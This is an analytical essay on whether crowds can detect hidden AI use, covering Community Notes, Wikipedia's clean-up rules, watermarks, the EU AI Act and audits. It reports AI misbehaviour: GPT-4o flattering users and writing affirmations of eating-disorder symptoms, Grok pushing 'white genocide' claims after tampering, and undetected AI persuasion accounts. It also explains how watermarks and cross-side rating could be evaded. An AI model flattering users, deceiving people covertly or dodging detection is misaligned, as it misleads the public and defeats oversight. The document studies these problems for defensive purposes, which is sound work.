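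Schilke and Reimann write in an article on the University of Arizona's website that the threat of exposure can encourage people to disclose their AI use if an organisation enforces its policy strictly. ICML's random assignment of reviewers suggests that a ban reduces AI use somewhat, but those reviewers were following a clear rule, not reacting to public accusations. Tabach's warning had no consistent effect. Some warned writers gave up the chatbot, but on average the warned group exchanged more messages with it than the unwarned group, and most warned writers still submitted text very close to its answers.

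Deterrence also depends on how accurate the accusations are. If an accusation does equal damage to guilty and innocent people, the extra cost that a writer can expect from using AI is:

extra expected cost = damage from an accusation × (TPR − FPR)

In Joos and colleagues' study, readers judged 43% of AI-altered LinkedIn posts and 22% of human-written ones to be AI. At those rates, using AI would raise a writer's chance of being accused by only 21 percentage points. If readers became more suspicious and both rates rose by ten points, that gap would stay the same, and so would the deterrent, but readers would accuse nearly 50% more innocent writers.

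## Whether crowd detection can work as oversight

Audiences have so far exposed hidden AI use one book, picture or review at a time, and partly by luck. To work as oversight, crowd detection would have to find such cases regularly and lead to a fair correction. A channel of this kind needs:

- coverage, meaning that it catches a reasonable share of hidden AI influence
- accuracy, so that most of its accusations are correct
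- speed, so that a correction arrives while people are still reading
- independence from the people and companies it oversees
- power to trigger a remedy, such as a label, a correction or the withdrawal of a model
- an appeal for people who think it has wrongly accused them
- resistance to manipulation

How many cases crowds need to catch depends on the problem. When a company changes a chatbot that millions of people use, one good report can be enough to fix the problem for everyone. But a report about one author who published a novel with undisclosed AI text does nothing about the others when thousands are doing the same.

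### Community Notes on X

Volunteers on the social network X can write a Community Note to add context to a post they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it only if enough raters from different political sides find it helpful.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces CONVEX, a collection of over 150,000 pairs of posts and notes in which the note concerned an image or video. Using keywords and an AI model, the researchers classed about 22,000 of the pairs as involving AI-generated media. Most of the others involved real pictures with misleading captions. In a sample they labelled by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones for 91% of AI images and 87% of AI videos.

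| | AI images | Miscaptioned images | AI videos | Miscaptioned videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median hours until the first note | 11.7 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Noted posts where raters reached consensus on a note | 30.5% | 28.4% | 36.2% | 29.5% |
| Notes rated helpful | 69.4% | 66.8% | 81.4% | 71.1% |

These hours cover only the time until someone wrote a note, so readers waited longer to see one. Chrysidis and colleagues cite a test from the system's pilot, in which people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. But a study of the full rollout found no significant fall in engagement, probably because the notes arrived too late. AI images also spread unusually well, and were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts in the collection as in the whole collection.

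The consensus figures overstate how well the system works, because raters can also agree that a note is unhelpful. If the last row of the table gives shares of the notes that reached consensus, only about 21% of the noted AI images and 29% of the noted AI videos received a note that raters judged helpful. These are rough estimates, since some posts have several notes.

CONVEX can't show how many AI posts the volunteers missed, because it contains only posts that received a note. It also leaves out posts that had disappeared by the time the researchers looked for them. It doesn't show how often the notes were right either, since the researchers didn't independently know where the pictures came from. Agreement across political sides is a good safeguard against partisan notes, but it doesn't help much when both sides share a wrong idea of what an AI picture looks like.

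Volunteers increasingly cite chatbots as evidence, often by linking to an answer from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

 

When Chrysidis and colleagues tested a version of Grok on images from the collection, it caught 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones. If half the images were AI, only about 71% of those Grok flagged would be AI. It caught 61% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 46% of those from late 2025. The test gave Grok only the images, and it may do better when it can search for their sources. But Elon Musk controls both X and Grok, so a note that relies on Grok is not fully independent of the companies that the crowd might need to check.

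### Wikipedia's clean-up project

Wikipedia's volunteers have more power, since they can remove what they find. In 2023 some of them founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal with machine-written text. *維基百科志工清理AI文章* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (yam News), describes how they work. A volunteer who notices a suspicious sentence checks whether the cited source supports it, finds out who added it, and looks at that person's other recent edits. The project's guide recommends talking to the editor first, and volunteers can take cases they can't resolve alone to a public noticeboard.

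Checking that a source exists isn't enough to catch AI writing. An AI-written passage in the article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, cited real works in German and French, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. A reader would have had to open them to notice.

In August 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule, G15, that lets administrators delete some AI-generated pages without the usual discussion. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor says bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the page must contain evidence that nobody checked it, such as a chatbot's "Here is your article about…" or sources that are invented or plainly irrelevant. A high detector score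 doesn't count. The rule therefore relies on traces of how the page was produced, which anyone can check, and an administrator decides instead of the person who complained.

Wikipedia has a newer, harsher procedure called *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*. Once the community has decided that someone has a history of AI use, other editors can undo that person's changes without reviewing each one. Anyone may restore the text after checking the sources and fixing the problems. This is a sensible form of appeal because it depends on whether the text is accurate, and nobody has to prove that a human wrote it. But good edits can disappear until a volunteer has time to check them.

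Restoring the text also doesn't clear the editor's name. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a site for forum administrators, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article. The editor complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation, without success. This is one person's unverified account, but it suggests that appeals are better at restoring articles than at clearing the editors who were accused.

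Wiki Education, a charity that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them (5.8%), according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The charity's staff support these editors, so the figure may not apply to new articles in general.

AI text can also enter an encyclopedia through its sources. The French technology outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references and footnotes pointing to 2,187 of those sites. A volunteer checking one footnote would see what looked like an ordinary news article. Wikipedia could find the references as a group because journalists had systematically identified the sites.

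### Forum moderators

Forum moderators are usually volunteers too, but their forums often have less detailed procedures. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large Reddit forums, r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience, banned AI submissions. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, some users complained that their answers had been wrongly deleted as AI-generated, and unclear rules on AI led to a moderators' strike in 2023.

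The workload makes careful checking difficult. r/ChangeMyView received about 7,000 comments a day during the Zurich experiment. Moderators would need about 58 hours a day to spend 30 seconds reading each one. If they wrongly flagged 1% of human comments, they would make about 70 false accusations a day.

Moderators therefore depend on members to tell them what to look at. Public accusations can start fights, so a forum has good reason to ban them. If it does, it needs a private way for members to report suspicions. Moderators can also explain their decisions, which gives a wrongly accused member something specific to answer. Pang and colleagues cite research in which explanations for removed posts helped people learn a forum's rules and reduced later removals.

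### When users noticed that a chatbot had changed

The most encouraging evidence for crowd oversight comes from two cases in which users noticed a change in a model itself. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot had begun to praise almost any idea and even support delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote.

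By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company hadn't stopped the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. It had no launch test for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement.

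User feedback had probably helped to cause the problem, because OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People may enjoy hearing that their idea is brilliant, but they have reason to doubt it once they see a chatbot say the same about strangers' terrible ideas. They can make this comparison when people post answers publicly, but not when each person rates only their own.

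OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. The company was also monitoring its own data that weekend, so users may not deserve all the credit for the reversal.

The second case involved Grok, which answers questions publicly on X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its instructions. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about South Africa. Chatbot answers usually vary, but Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points and concluded that someone had told it what to say.

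Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours. Late the next day, xAI confirmed that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" and said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and prevent staff from changing them without review. xAI also planned a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers "not caught by automated systems", according to Gizmodo.

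Users were right that someone had interfered with Grok, but they couldn't establish who or why, and xAI didn't name the employee. Somebody deleted many of the replies, so the copies that users and journalists had saved became an important record.

Both changes were large and sudden, and a single screenshot was enough to show other people the problem. Anyone could also repeat the test. The number of users helped as well. If each of n users independently has a probability q of noticing and reporting a change, then:

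chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting a problem, at least one of 10 million users will almost certainly report it, but the chance that any of 200 people reading a forum comment will do so is about 0.02%. Each company could also undo its change centrally, which nobody can do for thousands of separate books.

These advantages disappear when a change is too slight for a single user to notice, as in the experiment with hidden arguments for and against basic income. Platformer expects later interventions to be subtler and more personalised. Users can occasionally catch a narrower change, as in February 2025, when they discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. But both men are so famous that many users would have had a reason to ask about them.

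### How people could manipulate the reports

If a crowd can get a book withdrawn or an account banned, people have a reason to manipulate it. A rival or a political group could organise accusations against an honest writer, and the number of complaints wouldn't show whether they were coordinated or independent.

Requiring several complaints before an investigation reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it helps less for popular work. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting a book, and three reports trigger an investigation. A human-written book then has about an 8% chance of being investigated if it has 10,000 readers, and about an 87% chance if it has 50,000. Three people acting together can also trigger an investigation deliberately.

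X's requirement for agreement across political sides makes a coordinated attack harder, because accounts that always vote together count as one side. Attackers could get round this by running accounts that vote with opposing sides on ordinary posts and then vote together on the post they care about. Taking over or imitating a few prolific accounts could also have a large effect, since the most active 10% of volunteers write about 58% of the notes, according to a finding cited by Chrysidis and colleagues.

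AI makes it easier to fake members of the crowd. The Zurich researchers ran 13 accounts for months without members publicly identifying them as AI, and similar accounts could file reports, rate notes or defend a suspicious text. If each report takes 20 minutes to check, 1,000 plausible false ones would occupy one reviewer for more than eight working weeks.

Checkable evidence is a better defence than counting reports, because a stray chatbot reply in a text can be verified no matter who reports it. But people can fake screenshots, and someone with access to a file can plant a chatbot phrase in it. Whoever decides the case needs the original file and, if possible, a record of who changed it. Wikipedia keeps such a record for every article, but readers of an e-book usually don't have one.

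### Watermarks and content credentials

Companies can mark AI text when a model produces it, instead of relying on readers to spot it. In a simple text watermark, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. The text looks normal, but a person with the key can check for the watermark by counting how often the favoured words appear.

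Suppose ordinary text uses favoured words 50% of the time and watermarked text 60% of the time. Over n tokens (words or parts of words), the watermark's effect relative to chance variation is:

watermark / chance variation = (0.1 × n) / (0.5 × √n) = 0.2 × √n

Short comments are hard to check. For 50 tokens, the ratio is 1.4, which ordinary text would reach by luck about one time in 13. For 200 tokens it is 2.8, which ordinary text would reach about one time in 400, and for 1,000 tokens the chance is below one in a billion. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, meaning those under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

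Anthropic is adding a watermark to text from its new Claude models. Android Authority reports that the company's key can only estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It can't detect another company's model or confirm that a human wrote something, and the watermark is weaker in factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from. The watermark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or only helped with it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark if Claude tidied or translated it.

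Most readers can't check for the mark themselves because Anthropic currently limits access to its detector, though it plans to expand access. Wider access would help honest readers, but it would also let people who want to hide AI use reword a text until the mark disappears.

Images and other media can carry content credentials, which are digitally signed records of a file's origin and edits. These records can be strong evidence of provenance when they survive, but a screenshot usually doesn't preserve them, so their absence is little help in judging whether a picture is real.

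### The EU's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated content and to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. It also requires labels on some texts on matters of public interest. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

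These rules could cover far more text than readers can check, and regulators can impose penalties that a crowd can't. The rules will probably work best on large companies that want to keep doing business in Europe. An influence campaign running a freely downloadable model on its own computers has little reason to comply, and its operators may be hard to find.

Disclosure also may not stop persuasion, since warnings didn't remove the effect of the biased writing assistants. In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) similarly argues that transparency rules can help but can't by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

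### Random audits and access for researchers

A random audit can measure what the crowd misses. Auditors choose items by chance, whether or not anybody suspects them, and run a detector whose error rates they know. They can then correct the result for those errors:

estimated share of AI items = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 81 of 1,000 randomly chosen articles, catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.1% of human text. The estimated share of AI-written articles is then about 10%, with a sampling margin of error of roughly two percentage points. If readers had reported only two of the 81 flagged articles, the crowd's coverage would be about 2.5%.

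The auditors don't need to accuse any individual author, so an occasional false flag does much less harm. But the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it, and those can change when a new model appears. An audit of finished text also can't detect that a model supplied an argument if a person wrote it up.

Outside researchers can audit a chatbot with repeated prompts, as Velez and colleagues suggest, but they would learn more if companies recorded the changes they make to their models. The researcher Renée DiResta proposes that companies disclose when they have manually changed a model's behaviour in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision, and keep audit trails for its outputs. Publishing only a model's instructions would not reveal every change. Platformer recalls that Anthropic once amplified features inside a version of Claude so that it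 kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, a change nobody could have discovered by reading the model's instructions.

Chrysidis and colleagues could study Community Notes in CONVEX only because X publishes the notes and their rating history. They had to collect the posts separately and couldn't recover deleted ones. Companies also hold records that could reveal covert campaigns, such as the Russian and Iranian ones OpenAI announced. Those records contain private conversations, so researchers would need strict confidentiality rules. The researchers also wouldn't be very independent if the company chose who got access and what they could publish.

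### Readers raise flags and a separate body decides

The evidence best supports a system in which readers report possible cases but don't decide them. Their reports would be private and include evidence that someone else could check, such as a saved copy of a page, an invented source or an earlier version of a picture. Style alone could prompt a closer look, but it wouldn't be enough to establish undisclosed AI use.

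Reports would count as independent only if each contributed separate evidence, so repeated results from one detector would count once. This is stricter than Dibia's "corroborated suspicion", which requires only one person to cite production evidence.

A separate body would then examine the original material. Its members shouldn't work for the accused, the accuser or a company that sells detectors, and they shouldn't have awarded the prize or bought the book. The accused would see the evidence and could answer it before anyone published a name or imposed a sanction. Someone else would hear any appeal, which didn't happen in Orion Newby's case.

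The decision should state exactly what the body established. If the body finds that a model handled the text but can't tell who used it, it could reasonably issue a correction or label, but not punish the author. Regular random audits would show how many cases the system misses and whether its accusations are usually right.

Parts of this design already exist. Wikipedia requires concrete evidence for its fastest deletions, and ICLR had several people check suspected false references and let authors appeal. Their rules also make the decision easier by letting them act on an unreviewed page or a nonexistent source without proving who or what wrote the text.

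### The case against it

The main objection to such a system is that demanding better evidence protects innocent people largely by letting most hidden AI use go undetected. Suppose one text in ten is AI-made, and leftover prompts and similar artefacts appear in 5% of AI texts and 0.05% of human ones. If readers rely only on these artefacts, about 92% of their accusations will be right, but they will miss 95% of the AI texts.

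Crowd detection would mostly miss people who hide their AI use carefully. An amateur author who accidentally leaves a prompt in a book can be caught and lose a book deal, but a professional influence campaign can delete its prompts before publishing. People might also assume that a text nobody had successfully challenged was written by a human, which would make hidden AI text more persuasive.

A fair process takes time, and a false video can reach most of its audience in a day, long before a panel has asked its maker for the original file. A platform could attach a temporary warning while the panel investigates. But a false warning in the last days of an election could do lasting damage, and attackers would have a strong incentive to trigger one.

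Somebody also has to pay for the panel and choose its members. If AI companies or platforms fund it, they could weaken it by cutting its budget. If a government runs it, officials would judge how citizens produce political speech, and some might use that power against critics. For a small forum or literary magazine, even a modest panel could cost more than settling the disputes is worth.

Random audits and tests of the models may therefore be a better use of limited money, especially against influence too slight for any one person to notice. They would still miss problems that the auditors hadn't thought to test for, as OpenAI's launch tests did with sycophancy.
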